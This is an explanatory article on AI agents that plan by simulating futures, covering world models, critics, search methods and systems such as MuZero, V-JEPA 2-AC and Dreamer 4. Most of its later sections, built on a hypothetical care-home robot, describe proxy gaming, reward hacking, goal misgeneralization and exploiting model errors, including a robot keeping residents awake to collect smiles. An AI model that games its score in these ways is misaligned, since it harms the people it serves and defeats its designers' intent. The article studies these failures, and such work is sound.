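# AI agents that plan by simulating the future, and how their goals can depart from their designers' values

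## How does an agent plan by simulating the future?

In artificial intelligence, a planner is an agent that simulates the results of several possible plans and acts on the one with the best predicted score. Chess programs, the control systems of many chemical plants, and some robots work this way. A planner needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a rule that gives each predicted future a numerical score. People write that rule or train a neural network to supply part of it. Because the agent works towards the futures that score highest, it can pursue ends that nobody intended if the rule differs from what its designers wanted or if the predictions are wrong. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, disagree about how serious this problem is and whether ordinary engineering can deal with it.

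In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people and animals carry a small model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. According to *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), control engineers began using a similar kind of model in the 1950s, one that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) traces the version that plans over a short, moving window of time to the 1960s and 1970s. The method circulated informally among researchers in optimal control, and the chemical industry gave it its current name, model-predictive control.

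### The parts of a planner

Perception first turns readings from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the present state of the world. The world model then takes that state and an action the agent might take, and predicts the next state (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

The cost function assigns a number to a predicted state, and lower is better. Reversing the number's sign gives the score, which researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, usually call reward. Minimizing cost is therefore the same as maximizing reward.

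An agent can't simulate forever, and the number of steps it simulates or counts is its planning horizon. What happens after the horizon still matters, so most planners also have a critic, or value function, which is a learned estimate of the cost that will follow from a given state. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the expected sum of future costs from a state onward, given how the agent behaves from then on. The same state can therefore have a much lower expected cost for an agent that knows what to do in it than for one that doesn't.

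In LeCun's design, the fixed, hand-built part of the cost function is called the intrinsic cost, and the critic learns to predict its future values. The agent stores each state it meets or imagines, along with the time and the intrinsic cost. Later it retrieves an earlier state, uses the critic to predict the intrinsic cost that followed, and adjusts the critic to reduce the error.

The last part is the search, which proposes plans and improves them.

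### A care-home robot

Suppose a care home buys a robot to keep its residents company. Its designers have no instrument that measures good company, so they give the robot this cost for each hour:

cost = 2 × energy used − smiles seen

The world model predicts what an hour of each activity would bring.

| Activity | Smiles seen | Energy used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and talk | 12 | 2 | −8 |
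| Jokes | 15 | 3 | −9 |
| Idling | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The robot tells jokes because they have the lowest cost. The 2020 survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes a real robot, Reeti, that learned which grimaces, sounds and types of joke to use, using its audience's laughs and smiles as the reward.

The care-home robot goes through the same loop each time it has to act. Perception estimates the state of the lounge. The search proposes some plans, such as three hours of tea, or an hour of tea and then two of jokes. For each plan, the world model predicts the state after the first hour, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second hour, and continues to the horizon. The cost function rates every predicted state, and the robot adds up the ratings for each plan. The search uses these totals to propose better plans until it runs out of time or stops improving.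 The robot then carries out the first hour of the best plan, discards the rest, looks at the lounge again and starts over.

Replanning at every step lets the agent base its plan on what is actually happening. Nagabandi, Konolige and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, used this method to control a five-fingered robot hand, which learned to roll two balls around its palm from less than four hours of practice data. They credit the constant replanning with keeping the model's small errors from accumulating.

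As a formula, the agent chooses the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimize

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ) + V(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

Here s₀ is the present state, f is the world model, C is the cost function, V is the critic and n is the planning horizon. Many versions multiply later costs by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that the distant future counts for less. LeCun adds the critic's output at every predicted state, not only the last.

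The critic can change the decision. Over a three-hour horizon, jokes have a total cost of −27 and tea −24, assuming the third hour of jokes is as well received as the first. But three hours of jokes use 9 units of energy and leave the battery low, while three hours of tea use 6 and don't. Suppose the critic predicts a further cost for the evening of −10 if the battery is low and −16 if it isn't. The totals become −37 for jokes and −40 for tea, so the robot makes tea.

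In real systems, most of a plan's estimated value often comes from the critic. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, study planners that simulate only three steps and discount by 0.99 per step. If an agent earned the same reward at every step forever, those three steps would supply about 3% of the discounted total, and the critic would estimate the other 97%. Simulating more steps reduces the critic's share, but Nagabandi and colleagues found in their 2019 experiments that long horizons compounded prediction errors, while short ones made the hand greedy.

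### Searching for a good plan

If the robot chooses one of three activities each hour, an eight-hour shift has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible plans, and a computer can simulate them all. A robot arm that can bend each joint by any amount has infinitely many possible plans. Engineers have four common ways to plan when there are too many possibilities to simulate.

The crudest planning method is random sampling, in which the agent generates many plans at random, simulates each one and keeps the best. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) used it to make simulated robots walk and swim. It works poorly when plans are long or the robot has many joints, because a random sequence of movements rarely does anything useful.

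The cross-entropy method also samples plans, but it uses each batch to improve the next. It draws plans from a bell-shaped distribution around a current guess, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, fits a new distribution to those, and draws again. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the settings for a standard test in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The method draws 300 plans, keeps the best 30, and does this 30 times, so each round of planning simulates 9,000 plans.

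One weakness is that an early mistake by the world model determines where the search looks next. Cai and colleagues isolated this effect on two simulated bodies, a walker and a cheetah. They replaced the model's first selection of best plans with the plans that performed best in the simulator, then let the search continue with the model unchanged. This improved the final plan's real performance in all 12 combinations of task and random seed.

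Gradient search needs a world model and a cost function that are differentiable, as neural networks generally are. The agent can then calculate how slightly altering each action would change the total cost, and it shifts the whole plan in the direction that lowers the cost. This is quick, but the result depends heavily on the starting plan. *CEM-GD* (2021) notes that the search easily ends in a poor local optimum, a plan that no small change improves although much better plans exist. In the experiments of *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026), the cross-entropy method took roughly ten times as long as gradient search but often had a higher success rate.

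Combining gradient steps with sampling sometimes helps. Cai and colleagues added short gradient steps to the cross-entropy method and compared the result with extra sampling at the same planning budget. The average gain was 67.8 points out of a possible 1,000 on ten trained agents, picked because the model predicted a large improvement, and 0.2 points on the other 42.

Tree search suits problems made of separate choices, such as board games. Each move allows several replies, so the tree of possible games soon becomes too large for any computer to search in full. In the usual solution, which LeCun and Manyika describe, one network picks out promising moves so that the program explores only those, and another evaluates the resulting positions so that the program can prune the rest. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go far better than any human, works roughly this way. Bertsekas points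 out that its architecture is very close to model-predictive control. It looks many moves ahead and uses a trained evaluation of the final position as the critic.

All of these methods return the best plan they find, but a better one may exist. Yin and colleagues measured the effect of this in three published world models. They kept each model, its cost function and the number of simulated plans fixed, and changed only how the search drew its samples. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials, so the search caused at least 55% of the original failures.

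A weak search is a fairly harmless defect as far as an agent's goals are concerned, because it only makes the agent worse at achieving them. Improving the search is more worrying, since it makes the agent better at lowering whatever cost function it has, including a bad one.

### Planning and habit

Many agents act without simulating the future. They follow a policy, a learned rule that maps the present state directly to an action, somewhat like a habit. One example is Reeti, the joke-telling robot, which used Q-learning to estimate from experience the value of each action in each situation. LeCun's design includes both ways of acting. He calls the reactive mode Mode-1 and the planning mode Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

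The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose a resident has died and the other residents are mourning. A robot that has learned by habit to tell jokes at three o'clock will still tell them, and it may take several afternoons of failed jokes to unlearn the habit. A planner whose world model predicts that jokes will get no smiles today can switch to tea at once, with no new training.

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) states that planning takes more computation than calling a policy but is more likely to work in situations outside the training data. For example, AlphaZero's training produces a network that can pick a move instantly, but Bertsekas notes that the program does not rely on that network alone in play because the network is too inaccurate.

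In practice the two modes mix. LeCun proposes training the policy to imitate the results of planning, so that the agent can act without planning, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. A policy can also guide planning. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a search that samples its plans around the actions a policy outputs.

LeCun also makes an engineering case for planners, arguing that writing down an objective is simpler than programming a complete behavior. He adds that a preprogrammed behavior breaks when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. In 2017, experiments by Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues supported his argument on a small scale. They trained a world model once, on random movements, and could then give the simulated robot new tasks by changing only the reward function.

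Because changing one line is enough to give the agent a new task, a mistake in that line can give it the wrong one. In the care home, changing the weight on energy changes what the robot does without changing what it knows about the residents. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 makes jokes and tea tie at −6. Between 3 and 4, tea scores highest, and above 4 the robot stands in the corner all day.

### Where the goal can go wrong

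The designers want the residents to have good company. Three gaps separate that wish from what happens in the lounge, and each needs a different fix.

One gap lies between the designers' intention and the cost function. Smiles are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. If the residents would rather have tea and a conversation, the robot tells jokes anyway, because −9 is lower than −8, and no part of it has malfunctioned. A difference between what the cost function rewards and what its designers want is called a misspecification, and an agent with a misspecified cost function has outer misalignment. Designers often have the chance to make this kind of error. Joint-embedding world models, for example, predict a compressed description of the future instead of every pixel. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for all such models in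 use so far, people wrote the cost by hand after training.

Another gap lies between the cost function and the critic. Suppose that while the robot's critic was learning, the residents smiled most on evenings after tea cups had been on the tables in the afternoon. The conversation cheered them, but the cups were there every time, so the critic may have learned to value cups. If it did, a planner that relies on it will lay out cups instead of talking to the residents, even though the cost function still counts smiles. This is inner misalignment, also called goal misgeneralization, in which the learned parts of the agent pursue something other than the cost function.

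This use of the two terms follows Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of a series on AI systems that would learn roughly as brains do. He places outer alignment between the designer's intentions and the reward function, and inner alignment between the reward function and the learned value function. The terms come from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which applied them to a different setup. In that setup, a training process resembling evolution searches over whole agents, and the agent it finds may have its own objective. Byrnes thinks the two uses are more alike than different, but he warns readers not to confuse them. His version better fits a planner with a written cost function and a trained critic.

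The remaining gap is between simulated and real outcomes. The world model predicts 15 smiles from an hour of jokes. If the residents have already heard all the jokes and smile only 9 times, the real cost is 2 × 3 − 9 = −3, which is worse than idling. The cost function and critic may both be perfect here. The robot pursued the right goal but was mistaken about how to achieve it, so the failure is neither "outer" nor "inner". The failure is more troubling when the search chooses a plan because the world model overrates it, which is known as model exploitation.

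Distinguishing these helps explain why a more capable agent shouldn't be expected to correct its own goals. If a robot's measure of success is smiles, a perfect world model would just make it better at collecting them. A better cost function would not, on its own, fix a critic that has already learned to value cups. Byrnes adds that outer and inner alignment are not independent problems with separate solutions. For instance, tools that let engineers read what a neural network represents would help with both.

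Any of these gaps can also widen while the agent is in use. Goal drift is a growing difference between what the agent pursues and what its designers intended. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, partly to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the critic keeps learning, and only from situations the agent has met or imagined. If the critic wrongly predicts that an afternoon of music will lead to a dull evening, the robot has no reason to play any, and the mistake can persist for years, even as people who would love the music move into the care home.

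## Which AI systems plan this way today?

Most planners that researchers have built so far are narrow. They play board games, move a robot arm or click through websites. The best-known design for a general planner is still a proposal, which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted to the paper-sharing site OpenReview in June 2022. He called it a position paper and wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere in some form, so his contribution was to combine them.

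### LeCun's design

The configurator is the module with no counterpart in a simple planner. It sets up all the others for each task. If someone asked a robot to make tea, the configurator would tune perception to pick out cups and the kettle, and adjust the cost so that a full teapot lowers it.

The perception module keeps only the small part of the world's state that matters for the task. The world model makes predictions and fills in what the sensors miss. LeCun wants it to produce several plausible futures, because the world is never fully predictable, especially when it contains other agents. He considers designing and training the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. The actor carries out the search, and a short-term memory stores the records the critic learns from.

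The cost module adds up a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

IC is the intrinsic cost, TC is the critic (the "trainable cost"), and each numbered term pushes the agent towards a particular kind of behavior. LeCun suggests many drives for the intrinsic cost.

| Drive | What changes the cost |
|---|---|
| Pain | Physical overload and dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity raise it |
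| Hunger | Low energy reserves raise it, and a full supply lowers it |
| Fear | Easily recognized dangers, such as fire, raise it |
| Curiosity | A new situation lowers it |
| Agency | Having a visible effect on the world lowers it |
| Company | Contact with people, and their praise, lowers it |
| Empathy | The joy of nearby people lowers it, and their pain raises it |
| Movement | Standing up and walking lowers it, for a robot with legs |

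Some of these drives are easy to build. A battery gauge measures hunger well enough. Joy can't be measured directly, so that drive would have to rely on a proxy such as smiles, and critics object to the joy and praise drives for this reason. Hunger, pain and curiosity raise a different worry, because each can give a robot a motive to gain power.

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, but this only means that learning can't alter its individual terms. The configurator sets the weights u and v, and can change them from one task to the next. The same agent can therefore rank the same two futures differently at different times, just as the care-home robot switched from jokes to tea when its weight on energy changed.

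LeCun's agent can improve its world model even in the reactive mode, when a policy chooses its actions without planning. It predicts the next state, then corrects the model once it sees what happened. The agent has a single world model, which the configurator adapts to each task, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. But it can run several policies at once, much as a person can walk and chew while thinking about something else.

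### AMI Labs

LeCun is now trying to build systems of this kind at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), his new company in Paris. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. AMI raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its value at $3.5 billion before the investment and listed Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors.

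On its website, AMI Labs describes a plan similar to the one in the 2022 paper. It is developing world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. Agents would use these models to plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails", meaning limits on what a plan may do. Intended uses include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare.

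It is practical to ignore detail that a task doesn't require. An engineer studying a wing, for example, may need only its lift and drag. LeCun and Manyika describe neural networks that predict such overall properties without simulating the airflow in detail.

Some products that companies sell as world models cannot plan on their own. In O'Brien (2026), *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, LeCun complains that the term is becoming a buzzword. He uses it to mean something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", while other developers use it for software that generates interactive video games. A program that only generates scenes for a person to explore has no cost function and chooses no actions, so it could be at most one part of a planner.

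### Planning at the moment of action

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, showed that a planner could learn its own world model and still play at the highest level. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, needed the rules of each game. MuZero learned from play to predict the reward for a move, the value of the resulting position and the moves worth considering next, then ran a tree search over those predictions. Its reward was the result of the game in chess, Go and shogi, and the on-screen points in Atari video games. With 800 simulations per move, it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. With 50 per move, it set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games.

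DeepMind trained MuZero's world model to predict only quantities useful for choosing moves, not what the board or screen will look like. A person who inspects one of its simulated futures therefore can't simply look at the resulting position.

V-JEPA 2-AC, which LeCun helped develop, uses the same kind of planning to control robot arms. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned to predict a compressed description of the hidden parts of each clip, rather than their pixels. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot arm video to learn how a given movement changes the description. The robot videos weren't labeled with the task or whether the robot succeeded.

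To give the arm a task, a person provides a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a plan is

cost = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z describes the current camera image, s is the gripper's position, and P is the world model's prediction of the description after T actions. The double bars mean that the agent compares the prediction with the description of the photograph, number by number, and adds up the differences. It uses the cross-entropy method to find a plan that makes this sum small, and replans after each movement.

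The team tested the system on arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training videos. In three tests of reaching for a point in space, the gripper came within 4 centimeters of the target each time. Picking up an object and putting it elsewhere was harder, so the researchers gave the system photographs of two intermediate stages. The agent worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final photograph for four. In its announcement, Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% on this task with unfamiliar objects. The researchers also capped each movement at about 13 centimeters, because larger ones were unlike the model's training examples.

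A photograph is a convenient way to state a goal, but it leaves a lot out. This cost function measures only what the camera can see at the end of the plan, so a plan isn't penalized for knocking over a glass outside the frame.

SimuRA, which Deng, Hou and colleagues described in 2025, carries out tasks in a web browser and uses a language model for every part of its planner. The language model summarizes the current page, proposes actions, predicts in text what each would lead to, and scores each predicted result by how far it advances the user's goal. SimuRA succeeded on 32.2% of flight searches, while an existing web agent succeeded on none. It also completed up to 124% more tasks when planning by simulation than a matched version that reasoned step by step without it.

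SimuRA's score is more flexible than a goal specified by a photograph, but it is harder to check because it depends on how a language model rates progress rather than on an explicit formula.

Access to a simulator alone can achieve very little. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) tested agents built on vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. The agents could call a separate world model to preview the results of an action, but some did so less than 1% of the time. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions, and performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when the simulator was available or its use was required. The paper attributes most of these problems to the agents' poor judgment about when to simulate and how to interpret the results. SimuRA avoids part of this problem because its program runs the simulation every time and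 compares the outcomes itself. The paper's experiments used models that are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Training inside a simulation

Other agents practice in a world model and then act without it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents the clearest recent case, Dreamer 4, an agent built to play Minecraft, a video game of digging, crafting and building. A standard challenge is to find a diamond, starting with nothing. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

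An earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by playing the actual game. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps. Trial and error on that scale is impractical for a physical robot, which could break itself or hurt someone while learning. Dreamer 4 therefore learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practiced inside that model, without playing the actual game during training.

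The score came from another learned network, the reward model. The researchers used events logged in the recordings to mark when a player had completed one of 20 tasks, and the reward model learned to predict those marks. Dreamer 4 then simulated stretches of play, and training made actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic had predicted. A penalty kept the policy close to the behavior of human players. The researchers also excluded clips chosen for their success from the world model's prediction training to avoid "optimistic generations", simulated futures in which things go well too often.

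In tests, the agent played 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in seven (0.7%). An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the human players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games. Practice in simulation helped most with the hardest items.

People still supplied the long-range plan, as a fixed sequence of prompts that set the agent's next task during the tests. The critic multiplied later rewards by 0.997 for every step of delay, so a reward 333 steps away (17 seconds at 20 steps per second) counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one, but reaching a diamond takes about 20 minutes. Like the photographs of intermediate stages for the robot arm, the prompts did a job that LeCun would give to the configurator.

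During play, Dreamer 4's policy picks each action directly, without simulating the future. By a strict definition, then, Dreamer 4 isn't a planner, although a world model and a score shaped its policy during training. This difference affects how easily people can correct a wrong score. If someone gives V-JEPA 2-AC the wrong goal photograph, replacing the photograph changes the next plan. If Dreamer 4's reward model scores a failure as a success, training builds that error into the policy, and fixing the reward model has no effect on Dreamer 4's behavior until someone retrains the policy.

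### Do large language models plan?

The AI systems that most people use are large language models, and it is disputed whether they plan this way. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This procedure doesn't require it to simulate several futures or compare how well each would meet a goal.

LeCun thinks this is a basic defect. He grants that language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols, but in a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He has argued in many talks that a pure language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question, and doesn't search for the answer that best satisfies an objective. He doesn't deny that engineers can add a search on top, as they did in SimuRA.

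Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that language models get most of their abilities from imitation. They are trained mainly to predict what a person would write next, and they then write what they predict. On this view, a language model can produce a sensible travel plan without ever having scored a trip, because people have written many such plans.

That description fits the models of 2022 better than recent ones, because developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and no human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. A model that writes out an approach, finds a flaw and tries another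 is doing a kind of search, even if it keeps no explicit list of plans and scores. In July 2025 xAI stated that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of its pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Researchers have also found signs of planning inside networks that produce no such written reasoning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network behind Leela, a strong chess program, with its tree search switched off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity on the square of that future move harmed the network's choice of its present move far more than altering activity elsewhere usually did. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the future move to choose the present one.

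Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it". Internal features for the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". So the model had planned how the line would end and was writing towards that ending. It was looking only one line ahead, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had simulated and scored whole alternatives.

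The closest match to a full planner is a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that it formed plans internally, extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when they would not work. The researchers could steer the agent by altering its internal plan.

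A language model on its own is therefore best described as a policy that has learned to do some planning. In one respect, this makes its goals harder to determine than those of a system built to LeCun's design, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, whose cost function an engineer can read in a single line. A network that learned to plan by itself has no written cost function for its planning, so researchers have to infer its goals from its behavior and internal activity.

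## Why does choosing the best-scoring plan select for mistakes in the score?

Engineers can read a written cost function, but they can't tell from reading it how wrong it will be about the plan the agent chooses. Every score contains some error. A planner that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score (the lowest cost) tends to pick one that was scored too high, even if the scores are right on average. The overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans.

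### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the care-home robot considers ten ways to spend an afternoon, all of which would please the residents equally. Their scores still differ because each contains a random error. The highest-scoring plan is the one with the most favorable error, so the afternoon will probably go less well than the plan's score predicted.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They considered errors that are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of s. If the plans are equally good, the winner's score is too high by these amounts on average:

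| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s |

The last three rows come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which approximates the average largest value among n draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations. The overrating grows slowly, and going from a thousand plans to a million adds only about 1.6s.

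Neither normal errors nor equally good plans are essential. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that requires only that each plan's score be right on average. Call the chosen plan i and the truly best plan b. The agent chose i, so score(i) ≥ score(b). Plan b is the best, so value(i) ≤ value(b). Therefore

score(i) − value(i) ≥ score(b) − value(b).

The right-hand side is the error in one particular plan's score, which averages zero. The left-hand side is the amount by which the winning plan is overrated, and it must therefore average zero or more.

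The effect shrinks when some plans are clearly better than others, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. Smith and Winkler simulated three plans with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of s, the best plan won 73% of the time and the winner's score was 0.54s too high on average. With a spacing of 3s, the best plan won 98% of the time and the overrating fell to 0.07s. These figures come from their 2007 correction to the paper. Because of an error, the original simulation gave an overrating of only 0.22s for a spacing of s.

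Errors that affect every plan alike do less damage. If the robot overestimates how cheerful the residents are today, it overrates tea and jokes by similar amounts and still makes the same choice between them. Errors that inflate the scores of only a few plans are more dangerous, because a search can find those plans and pick them.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the curse inflates the chosen plan's estimated value but doesn't necessarily make the choice worse. If ten plans are equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest estimate does no harm. The harm comes when the agent relies on the inflated estimate, for example to decide that the plan justifies a risk. Builders who bid for contracts face a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The lowest bidder is often the one who underestimated the costs most, and may lose money on the job.

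### How much of the winner's advantage is real?

Plans usually do differ in value, so a high score is a mixture of merit and luck. Write the score as U = V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent, normal and average zero, then a plan with score u has an expected true value of

u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)),

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When the errors are as large as the real differences between plans, this fraction is one half, so half of the winner's apparent advantage is real.

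Choosing plans by a noisy score can still achieve much of the possible gain. Suppose the true value V and the error X both have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the robot compares 100 plans. The winner's score will be about 3.5 points above average, and its true value about 1.8 points above average. With a perfect score, the robot would have chosen a plan about 2.5 points above average, so the noisy score achieves roughly 70% of the possible gain. Comparing more plans further increases the winner's expected true value.

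The same formula can change which plan the agent should choose. Suppose the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 2 points. A familiar tea party scores 5, with an error standard deviation of 1 point, and a novel entertainment scores 6, with an error standard deviation of 3 points. The tea party's expected value is 5 × 4/5 = 4 and the entertainment's is 6 × 4/13 ≈ 1.8, so the agent should choose the tea party even though the entertainment has the higher score.

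Smith and Winkler recommend treating each score as a noisy estimate and combining it with prior beliefs, which removes the optimizer's curse if the probabilities are right. Ben-Haim raises the problem of where to get those probabilities. An agent that invents a plan nobody has tried may have little idea how wrong the plan's score is.

Rare but enormous errors are much worse. Suppose the score is exactly right, except that one plan in a thousand triggers a software glitch that adds 100 points. True values again have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the glitch is unrelated to a plan's merit.

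| Plans compared | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 |

With 100 plans, the search usually misses the glitch and picks a good plan. With 3,000, it finds the glitch 95% of the time and then picks the best of the few plans that trigger it, even if they are all mediocre. With 10,000, about ten plans trigger the glitch, so the search achieves no more than comparing ten plans would. If a rarer glitch added 10,000 points, the same decline would happen again on a larger scale.

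A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and that very high true values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. They prove that as the required score rises without limit, the average true value of the plans that reach it falls back to the average of all plans.

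A plan can get a very high score through one huge error, or through a combination of merit and a smaller error. When huge errors are common enough, nearly all the top-scoring plans got there by error alone, so they are no better than plans picked at random. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result for cases where errors are still independent of true value but become rare fast enough as their size increases. In these cases, raising the required score increases the true value of the selected plans without limit, provided there is no ceiling on how good a plan can be.

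Their title refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". These results make the law more precise. The loss from optimizing a proxy depends on the size of its largest errors and on whether those errors coincide with bad outcomes.

### What the score leaves out

So far the errors have been random. But a proxy can also go wrong systematically, by omitting something that people value.

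Suppose the robot can always get one more smile by keeping the residents up a little longer. They lose one minute of rest for the first smile, two for the second, three for the third, and so on. They value each smile as much as five minutes of rest, so the first four smiles leave them better off and the fifth makes no difference. A robot that counts only smiles has no reason to stop there, because each further smile still raises its score. After nine smiles, the residents are back where they started, and after twenty, their net loss is equivalent to 110 minutes of rest.

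*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value several features of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so an agent can't increase them all at once. The agent's score counts only some of the features, and the agent eventually pushes that score as high as it can go. The theorem also assumes that, for any level of human utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each further increase in a feature adds less value and takes more resources, as in the example of smiles and rest.

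Under these assumptions, optimizing the incomplete proxy score eventually pushes human utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. For any utility level u, the set of states with utility at least u is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. Slightly reducing an omitted feature in that state frees resources to increase a counted one, which raises the proxy score further. The new state must lie outside the set, with utility below u. An agent that keeps raising the proxy score therefore eventually has to leave the set.

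The theorem describes where optimization ends up, and outcomes may improve for a long time before that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its users and owners value advertising revenue, meaningful interaction, variety and the well-being of the community, but the score includes only two of the four. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. In their simulation, it eventually becomes negative whichever two the designers include.

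The weakest assumption is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Residents can't get less than zero hours of sleep, so the damage from lost sleep is limited, though it may still be terrible. The theorem also assumes that the agent can trade every omitted feature for a counted one. If the robot can't affect the residents' sleep, leaving sleep out of the score does no harm. For the same reason, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot that holds the omitted features constant does no harm in their model. They also show that people can keep things improving by revising the score as circumstances change, if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

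An incomplete goal causes similar trouble when a plan only has to meet a condition, rather than maximize a score. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, define a stated goal as misaligned if at least one plan achieves it without achieving what the person really wants. In their example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea, and the shortest plan uses the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The person didn't think to ask for good leaves, partly because they had imagined the robot climbing a ladder to fetch them, which this robot can't do. Mechergui and Sreedharan think a basic cause of misspecification is that people choose a goal by imagining how the agent will pursue it, and the agent then finds a plan they hadn't imagined.

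### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

It would be useful to know which simplifications are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

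A proxy is hackable if an agent could ever raise it by switching to a policy that is actually worse, even if the agent is unlikely to make that switch.

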